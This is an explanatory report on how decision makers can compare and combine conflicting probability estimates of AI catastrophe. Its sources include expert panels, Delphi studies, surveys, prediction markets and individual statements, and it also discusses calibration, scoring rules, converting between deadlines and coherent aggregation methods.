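# How governments and AI labs can combine conflicting estimates of AI risk

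## What estimates of AI danger reach decision makers?

An estimate of AI risk is the probability someone assigns to a serious harm from AI, which can range from an accident that kills dozens of people to human extinction. Researchers, experienced forecasters, company staff and bettors all produce these estimates, and they differ, often by a factor of a hundred or more. Governments and AI companies have to decide how to use them.

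Between June and September 2026, a legislator could have come across three estimates that are hard to reconcile. In June, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported that specialists gave on average a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June, the median expert (the middle one when answers are ranked) gave a 0.08% chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. Then in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk, 2026).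 Within days, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

The largest of these numbers is about 270 times the smallest. Part of that gap exists because the numbers describe different events. Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, whereas Hubinger meant the death of everyone. To make sense of the rest, a legislator's staff would have to establish which numbers concern the same event and whether they are consistent with each other. They would then need a formula for combining the numbers, and would have to decide how much weight to give a good track record or an actively traded market. After that, they could ask whether the remaining disagreement would change what the legislature ought to do. All of this depends on knowing where the numbers come from,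 since an estimate of 10% could be a guess on social media or the work of people whose past forecasts have been scored.

### Platforms, markets and panels

On an open forecasting platform, anyone with an account can post a probability. Forecasters are rewarded mostly with standing. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions*, for example, describes leaderboards that rank people by accuracy against others in the same contest. Metaculus, another such platform, hosts several questions about AI catastrophe. One is *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches humans across intellectual work. In one snapshot, 70 people had answered it, with a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. For both figures to hold, the upper half of the forecasts must average at least 25%, so the headline figure of 1% covers some people who are nearly certain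 that humans will survive and others who are much less sure.

Different people also forecast on different Metaculus questions. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* says this is why Metaculus figures on a single topic can be inconsistent. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives an older example, in which forecasts on one question gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100, while forecasts on a set of others implied a 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of the population by the same year. The two figures are compatible, since a catastrophe of that size could leave survivors, but the fortyfold gap is probably due in part to different people answering the questions.

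Prediction markets reward accurate forecasters with money, while the platforms rank them on leaderboards. Users trade shares that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so people usually read a price of seven cents as a probability of about 7%. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* explains that demand sets the price, rather than experts or a bookmaker. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) puts trade on public markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi at billions of dollars a month. Much of that money is bet on questions irrelevant to regulators. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that sport makes up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Traders also collect only when a question resolves, so no one could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct.

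Some organisers select their forecasters instead of accepting anyone who volunteers. The 0.08% and 1% figures come from one such standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts plus 60 superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Experts earn about $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The organisers write down in advance how they will settle each question, sometimes using outside data and sometimes using the panel's own later answers. Carefully selected forecasters still disagree. In an earlier tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*.

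### Surveys, Delphi studies and personal statements

A one-off expert survey asks many specialists for estimates once and never scores their answers. In the best-known example, run in 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. Respondents received around $50 for answering, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, and the payment did not depend on accuracy. The median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. One version sets no deadline, so humanity's survival to any given date could not prove an answer wrong. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

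*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection and framing among the known weaknesses of such surveys, and the effects of both can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% when researchers put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and were not a sample of AI researchers, but the wording had also changed slightly and two years of AI progress had passed. AI Impacts has a fair defence against the charge of selection bias, because its invitation did not mention risk and respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%.

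Question framing is harder to defend against. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which people gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when the organisers asked for a percentage. When they asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. At least one of the two formats therefore failed to capture what respondents believed.

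The 21.5% figure comes from a three-round Delphi study, an anonymous survey in which participants see how the others answered and why after each round, and may then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues chose participants for their expertise in AI risk, not their forecasting record, and they describe the results as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The forecast period ends in 2030, which makes the estimate easier to check. But the definition of catastrophe includes civilisation-scale damage to things like privacy and democratic norms, as well as deaths and financial losses, and somebody would have to judge whether such damage had occurred.

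Individuals also give their own estimates in interviews and posts. Insiders call this number a p(doom), the speaker's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Speakers differ on whether that means extinction, collapse or loss of control. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists several estimates. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, gives 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would hear an airline's safety chief give one-in-ten odds of disaster.

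Shendruk objects that no data support Hubinger's figure. That is true, as it is of nearly every number in this field. AI Impacts argues that policy relies on somebody's guess in any case, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is making the decision. This argument supports asking many people much more than it supports any one person's figure. Such figures are also easily distorted when repeated. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly, then changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later.

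### Risk models and AI forecasters

A risk model replaces a single guess with a calculation. In an invented example, an analyst puts the yearly chance that a criminal group tries an AI-assisted attack on a power grid at 20%, the chance that the attack succeeds at 10%, and the chance that the resulting blackout kills more than a thousand people at 5%. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of 0.1%. Critics can dispute each step separately, and investigators can check some steps, such as how often attacks succeed, against records. Where no records exist, the analyst relies on expert judgement. The method doesn't reward experts for accuracy, and its result is then no better than their opinions.

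AI systems now produce estimates too. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 human researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models agreed more closely than the researchers, but Kauk thinks they are probably repeating their training data, including published expert polls.

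Machine forecasters need to be tested on questions that resolve after the forecast, because the answers to older questions may already have leaked into their training data. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes this problem. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way, because a benchmark can't wait for the outcome.

### Odds, calibration and the Brier score

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

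| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |

Probabilities of 1% and 0.1% are less than one percentage point apart, but in log-odds they are almost as far apart as 10% and 1%. Most of the dispute over AI risk is about probabilities in this low range, so the choice of scale matters a good deal when averaging estimates.

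Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 10% chance. She is well calibrated at that level if about five happen, but if fifteen happen, her estimates were too low.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecast can reduce. The second is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe.

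The same formula shows why forecasts of small probabilities are hard to score. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the expected penalty for her error is only 0.009², or 0.000081. Even over a hundred such independent questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case she scores better than a forecaster who correctly said 1% each time.

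### Why averages do well

Combining estimates helps because people err in different directions. Suppose each of 25 estimates typically misses by 20 percentage points and the errors are independent. The average then typically misses by 20/√25, or 4 points. Now suppose half of the error variance is shared because everyone has read the same reports. The average then typically misses by about 14 points, and raising the number of estimates to 2,500 hardly changes that, because averaging reduces only the independent errors. For the same reason, it is misleading to count Kauk's 241 models as 241 independent estimates, and to a lesser degree to count the answers of any group whose members have seen one another's answers as independent.

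Even when forecasts aren't independent, the Brier score of their average is never worse than the average of their individual Brier scores. If two people say 10% and 30% and the event doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.09, which averages 0.05, while their mean forecast of 20% scores 0.04. But the average score can be far from a typical person's score. On the Metaculus question about extinction after AGI, the mean of 13.2% would score 0.017 if humanity survives, while somebody at the median of 1% would score 0.0001.

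### Extinction questions cannot be scored in time

The discussion of rewards and records so far assumes that questions eventually get answered. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human will die, and it is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2300, too late for an official deciding on a rule this year. A worse problem is that as long as anyone is alive to score the forecasts, a forecaster who said 0% will have a perfect record, so waiting longer would not help.

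Forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, when estimating the chance of a rare event, as insurers can for floods. There are no past cases of AI-caused extinction, and the nearest candidates, such as earlier technologies or the extinction of other species, seem comparable only to someone who already accepts much of the argument that AI could cause extinction. Saeri and colleagues write that the lack of historical base rates also makes estimates especially hard to calibrate for two risks well short of extinction, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and dangerous capabilities.

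Organisers can partly test forecasters on events smaller and nearer than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert put the probability at 62%. Organisers can score such a question within a working lifetime, and they can score questions about AI progress much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a set of forecasts about a single year. People disagree about what a good score on these questions implies about a forecaster's judgement of extinction risk, and no scoring rule can settle that disagreement.

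## Are the estimates about the same event?

Anyone comparing two estimates of AI risk should first check whether they concern the same event. Estimates can differ in how much harm must occur, when it must happen, how directly AI must cause it and what else the forecaster assumes. They also come from different kinds of people, who may answer the same question differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how much the choice of event can matter. The institute brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics. The concerned group gave a median probability of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. The medians were 32% and 1% for the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They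 were 40% and 30% for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The two groups disagree about this century, but a journalist who quoted the sceptics' 30% next to the concerned group's 20% would make the sceptics look more worried.

Estimates of different events can still conflict, because an event that cannot happen without another cannot be more probable than it. If AI kills everyone within the next decade, it will also have killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Anyone who gives the first event more than 10%, as Hubinger does, must therefore give the second more than 10%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the second event 5%, even assuming rapid AI progress, so the difference in definitions cannot explain their disagreement. But one person could hold both the Delphi study's 21.5%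 and the panel's 0.08% without contradiction, because a loss of $100 billion is far more likely than the death of 800 million people.

### The main estimates side by side

All the figures below are medians, except that Saeri and colleagues report means and Hubinger speaks for one person.

| Source | Probability | Harm threshold | Deadline | Condition | Attribution to AI | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
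| Saeri and colleagues | 21.5% | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable damage to society | September 2030 | No added safeguards | Dangerous AI capabilities | AI risk specialists |
| Saeri and colleagues | 12% | Same | September 2030 | Pragmatic safeguards | Dangerous AI capabilities | AI risk specialists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Wave 9 | 62%; 70% | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | None | AI-driven event | Experts; superforecasters |
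| Forecasting Research Institute, Wave 9 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Slow AI progress | AI as direct cause | Experts |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Wave 9 | 1%; 5%; 10% | Same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Rapid AI progress | AI as direct cause | Experts |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | Any AI advances | AI researchers |
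| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | Same | None | None | Loss of control over AI | AI researchers |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 5% | Same | 100 years | None | Any AI advances | AI researchers |
| 2022 tournament | 3%; 0.38% | Extinction | 2100 | None | AI as cause | AI experts; superforecasters |
| Forecasting Research Institute, adversarial collaboration | 20%; 0.12% | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | None | AI as cause | Concerned group; sceptics |
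| Hubinger | Over 10% | Death of everyone | Ten years from September 2026 | None stated | AI as cause | One person |

No two rows match in all five columns that describe the question and the people who answered it. The most informative comparisons are between rows from the same source that differ in only one column, because the organisers changed one thing and held the rest fixed.

### What the expert panel forecast in Wave 9

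The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 9 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities and written reasons. For several questions, it also asked for separate answers under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

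Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Respondents mostly expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A regulator can learn something about accident risk from these answers, but very little about extinction. Superforecasters are commonly believed to worry less about AI than experts do, which was true of extinction in the 2022 tournament but not of this smaller disaster.

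For the much larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the institute's headline was that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 rapid progress raises the expert median from 0.08% to 1%, more than twelvefold.

Each figure assumes a particular scenario, so a reader who wants an overall forecast has to decide how likely each scenario is. Somebody who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and treats everything else as slow, would arrive at 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.08%, or about 0.26%, by 2030. The same weights give 3.6% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* prompted an argument about whether the panel had already supplied such weights. One summary of an earlier wave said the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% probability and slow progress 28%. A reader objected that this misreported the answers,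 because the organisers had asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for 2030. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 23% for rapid progress while giving it no chance. The objection is correct, so those percentages can't be used to weight the Wave 9 figures.

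The 2022 tournament used the same threshold of a tenth of humanity but didn't specify how fast AI would progress. Its participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. The group medians for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. An unconditional answer from the Wave 9 experts would presumably fall between 0.08% and 1%, so we can't tell from these figures whether experts have become more worried since 2022.

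Experts may also disagree about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. When the institute calculated AI's share separately for each respondent, the median was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI dangers as independent of AI. Two panelists could therefore expect the same pandemic, started by someone who had used a chatbot in the laboratory, and disagree about whether AI caused it. Asking about total deaths from all causes would avoid that problem, but a regulator would learn less about AI from the answers.

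### What the Delphi experts counted as a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. They found 272 experts in 37 countries through a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, nominations from colleagues, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

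The team invited 826 people who were in the database or had been nominated by a colleague, and 163 of them completed the survey. Much of the remaining panel presumably nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Participants also rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. The pool was 120 people for dangerous capabilities but only 34 for environmental harm.

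Each expert answered under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on without additional AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by September 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five and was at least 5% for all 24. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget, so one expert may have imagined a licensing regime and another a voluntary code. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore a rough measure of how much the experts think policy could help, not an estimate of the effect of any particular policy.

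The way the team averaged the answers also matters. Each expert distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and the team took the mean of the points on each level. Suppose four experts put 2, 3, 5 and 76 points on "catastrophic". The mean is 21.5 and the median is 4. Saeri and colleagues report that their actual participants also diverged sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophe. A worried minority can raise the mean far above the median, so a Delphi mean isn't directly comparable with a Wave 9 median.

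The definition of "catastrophic" is also looser than the word's usual meaning. On the severity scale, a financial loss of $100 billion counts as "economic collapse", although it is only about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The team set the threshold at $10 billion during testing, then raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year. A $50 billion loss now fits no level, because "severe" stops at $10 billion.

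The median expert in Wave 9 expects $25 billion in cybercrime losses to be reported to the FBI in 2026, and more in later years, even if AI progress is slow. Over five years, the losses would total well over $100 billion. The severity scale has no rule for whether separate crimes can be added together or how much of the crime AI must be responsible for, so an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe could count these losses or leave them out.

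Adding up the 24 risks would also be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because they didn't ask for the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks.

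Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened its coverage of the study by putting the odds at one in five that, within five years, AI acquires dangerous abilities with weapons or does harm on a scale that "could kill millions". That sentence leaves out the $100 billion alternative and the assumption that nobody adds safeguards, so a reader would take it as a forecast of mass death.

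The smaller Wave 9 event allows a fairer comparison with the Delphi figure, because it also counts $100 billion of damage. Wave 9 respondents gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62% gives roughly 16%, although medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly. So the expert panel's estimates range from about 16% for the smaller event by 2031 to between 0.08% and 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. The difference in threshold alone could explain most of the 270-fold gap between the Delphi study and the panel. Some disagreement probably remains, because the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a single category of risk and required a million deaths, while Wave 9 required 50.

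### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, most recently in 2024. Its FAQ lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the latest published answers date from autumn 2023 and don't reflect how researchers have reacted to the past three years.

To test the wording of the extinction question, the organisers of the 2023 survey randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The general version asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median of 1,321 answers was 5%. The second version asked about the same outcome through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median of 661 answers was 10%. The third version added a limit of 100 years to the general version, and the median of 655 answers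 was 5%.

Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The doubling exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general version and 51% for loss of control. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, but the medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. AI Impacts concludes only that the median researcher gives at least 5% for either version, and the results support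 that.

The choice between a mean and a median can change the reported result more than the question's wording does. Every respondent also gave a probability that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run. The median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%, so a newspaper could accurately have reported either that researchers' fears had dropped by about a third or that they hadn't changed.

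According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspaper headlines about the survey were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the extinction questions also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote about other outcomes when they had the chance.

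Answers about dates are at least as sensitive to how the question is asked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked half of their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the year with a 50% chance was 17 years away for the first half and 34 for the second. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted both equally and got a combined date of 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions also differed in other ways, but an occupation is largely a set of tasks, and it's hard to see what respondents could have known about AI that would explain a gap of almost 70 years. Any estimate of risk that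 starts "once AI outperforms humans" is subject to the same uncertainty.

The largest effect of format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to about one in 15 million. Respondents were college graduates, 912 of them in the original survey. In the follow-up, the institute both asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and first showed respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The percentage format may have pulled people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, but the examples may equally have pulled them towards very small numbers. The test can't separate these effects or establish which answer was closer to what people believed.

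AI Impacts has a reasonable reply about its own respondents. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those answers can't all be failed attempts to express tiny probabilities. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. This evidence makes it unlikely that respondents who said 5% meant one in a million, but it doesn't show that they would still say 5% after seeing the lightning example. A survey could easily test that by giving half of them each format.

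### Converting between deadlines

Two estimates with different deadlines can be put on the same footing if the yearly chance of catastrophe stays constant. Let *p* be the probability over *t* years. The chance of getting through those years is 1 − *p*, and the probability over *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/*t*).

If the risk of catastrophe is 10% per decade, the chance of getting through each decade without one is 0.9. There are 7.4 decades between 2026 and 2100, and 0.9 to the power of 7.4 is about 0.46, so the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is about 54%. Multiplying 10% by 7.4 would give 74%, and the same method would give more than 100% for a period three decades longer.

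Converting estimates to the same length of time can make a disagreement look larger. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and the 3% from AI experts in the 2022 tournament appear to differ by a factor of about three. But the experts' forecast covered more than 78 years, and at a constant rate their 3% amounts to about 0.4% per decade. Over a decade, the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 25.

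There are good reasons to doubt that the rate is constant, and the Wave 9 medians already imply that it isn't. The table below shows the average yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that the medians imply from mid-2026 to the end of each deadline year.

| Period | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

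These rates are approximate because the median answers for different years may come from different people. In the rapid scenario, the yearly risk roughly halves after 2050. Extending the 2030 figure of 1% at a constant yearly rate would give 15% by 2100, while the median expert answer was 10%. In the slow scenario, the yearly risk first rises and then falls, and the same method would give 1.3%, while the median answer was 2%.

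Such patterns make sense if the danger is greatest when AI systems first surpass people. Getting through that period might mean that safeguards work, which would make later decades safer. Some Wave 9 panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. But the yearly risk could keep rising if dangerous systems become cheaper and more people can run them.

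Uncertainty about the rate also makes the conversion wrong, even if the true rate never changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI is safe, with no risk at all, or dangerous, with a 20% chance of catastrophe every decade. Her estimate for the next decade is 10%. Over 74 years it is 40%, not the 54% that a constant 10% risk per decade would give, because each decade without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI is safe. A colleague might instead believe that the first superhuman system has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and that there is no danger afterwards. His estimate is 10% for both the next decade and 2100. A legislator's assistant who knows only that a forecaster said 10% for the next decade can conclude that the same person's figure for 2100 is at least 10%, but would have to ask the forecaster for anything more precise.

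## How can inconsistent estimates be made consistent?

Suppose one crowd of forecasters gives a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and another gives a 3% chance of the same catastrophe by 2050. They can't both be right, because a catastrophe that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Forecasting platforms and panels publish many forecasts on related questions, and anyone can check them for contradictions like this one without waiting to see what happens.

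Probabilities that obey the rules of probability are called coherent. For AI risk, the most useful rules are that a later deadline can't lower a probability, that extinction can't be likelier than catastrophe, and that conditional forecasts must average to the unconditional one. If *r* is the chance of rapid AI progress, then

P(catastrophe) = *r* × P(catastrophe if progress is rapid) + (1 − *r*) × P(catastrophe if it is not).

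A forecaster who puts the risk at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% otherwise can't consistently put it at 6% overall, however likely she thinks rapid progress is. An overall estimate of 4% would imply a 75% chance of rapid progress, and someone should ask her whether she believes that.

A group's median can break some of these rules even if every member obeys them, but it can't break the rule about deadlines if the same people answer both questions. If a platform's median for 2050 is lower than its median for 2030, either different people answered or some of them contradicted themselves.

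### A check on the panel and the Delphi study

The expert panel's medians pass the simple checks. They rise with each later deadline, and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress is 10%, below the 15% for a catastrophe from any cause.

The panel's figure of roughly 16% for a major AI-driven harm event by 2031 is less secure, because it multiplies two medians (0.62 × 0.25). Suppose three forecasters give the event a 20%, 62% and 90% chance of happening by 2050, and a 50%, 25% and 10% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens by 2050. The medians are 62% and 25%, as in the survey. But multiplying each forecaster's two figures gives chances of 10%, 15.5% and 9% by 2031, with a median of 10%.

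The Delphi study needs a different check, because its 24 risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from the five most severe at 21.5%, 21%, 18%, 16.6% and 12.8%. The chance of at least one of these catastrophes can't be lower than the largest figure, 21.5%, or higher than their sum, 89.9%. If the five were independent, it would be 63%. Likewise, eighteen 10% risks create an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they are independent, but only a 10% chance if they always happen together.

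Apart from damage to things like democracy and privacy, nearly anything that counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study would also count as a major harm event for the panel. If both groups were right, eighteen 10% risks would have to fit within a total of about 16%, which is possible only if they largely describe the same catastrophe. Some clearly do, but the comparison can't show how much they overlap. Overlap also can't explain the whole gap, because the estimate for dangerous capabilities alone is 21.5%, already above 16%. The rest must come from differences in definition and method, or from real disagreement.

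### The nearest consistent set

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed a general repair for such contradictions, which they called the coherent approximation principle. It replaces the stated probabilities with the nearest set that obeys the rules. If the stated probabilities are *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the repaired ones are the coherent *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on that minimise

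(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + …

If the two crowds at the start of this section are weighted equally, the consistent pair closest to their original estimates is 3.5% for both deadlines, which moves each figure by half a point. If the first crowd had three times as many forecasters and each person counted equally, the answer would be 3.75% for both.

This repair gives the same figure for 2030 and 2050, which implies that there is no risk in the twenty years between. Neither crowd said this, and hardly anyone believes it. The nearest consistent set of estimates usually only just satisfies the rule that the original numbers broke, so its details shouldn't be read as forecasts.

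Averaging can produce inconsistent estimates that need repair, even when every forecaster is consistent. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues) gives an example with three people who each skip a question. One puts event A at 75% and event B at 20%. Another puts A at 60% and A and B together at 40%. The last puts B at 0% and A and B together at 0%. Nobody has contradicted themselves, but the averages are 10% for B and 20% for A and B together, which is impossible. This can easily happen on open platforms, where people answer whichever questions they like.

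Predd and colleagues also prove that the repair never worsens the total Brier score, whatever happens. In the example of the two crowds, the average score improves from 0.00125 to 0.001225 if there is no catastrophe by 2050, and from 0.471 to 0.466 if one happens between the deadlines. The gain can be tiny when the probabilities are small. The guarantee also applies only to the total score, so an individual forecast can get worse. For example, raising the 2050 forecast from 3% to 3.5% makes that forecast slightly worse if no catastrophe happens.

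Predd and colleagues applied a fast version of the method to five existing sets of forecasts to measure the gains in practice. Each person had judged 34 events, many of them combinations such as "A and not B". The table gives Brier scores. Someone who always answers 50% would score 0.25.

| Panel | People | Individual forecasts | Plain average | Repaired and combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students on share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
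| Students on the economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball fans, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball fans, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston homeowners on property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The repair lowered the score by 3% to 14% compared with plain averaging. The theorem guarantees some improvement in that score, so a measure without this guarantee is a fairer test. Predd and colleagues also measured how much higher the forecasts were for events that happened than for events that didn't. By that measure, repairing and combining beat plain averaging in four of the five panels and made no difference in the fifth. The panels were small and answered short-term questions, none of which was about anything as rare as a global catastrophe.

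Users of the method also have to choose the order of the steps. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) distinguishes repairing each person's answers before pooling them, pooling before repairing, and doing both at once. Suppose one person says 4% by 2030 and 3% by 2050, and another says 1% and 5%. Repairing first gives 2.25% and 4.25%. Pooling first gives 2.5% and 4%, which is already consistent, so the first person's contradiction disappears unnoticed. With squared distances, doing both at once gives the same answer as pooling first.

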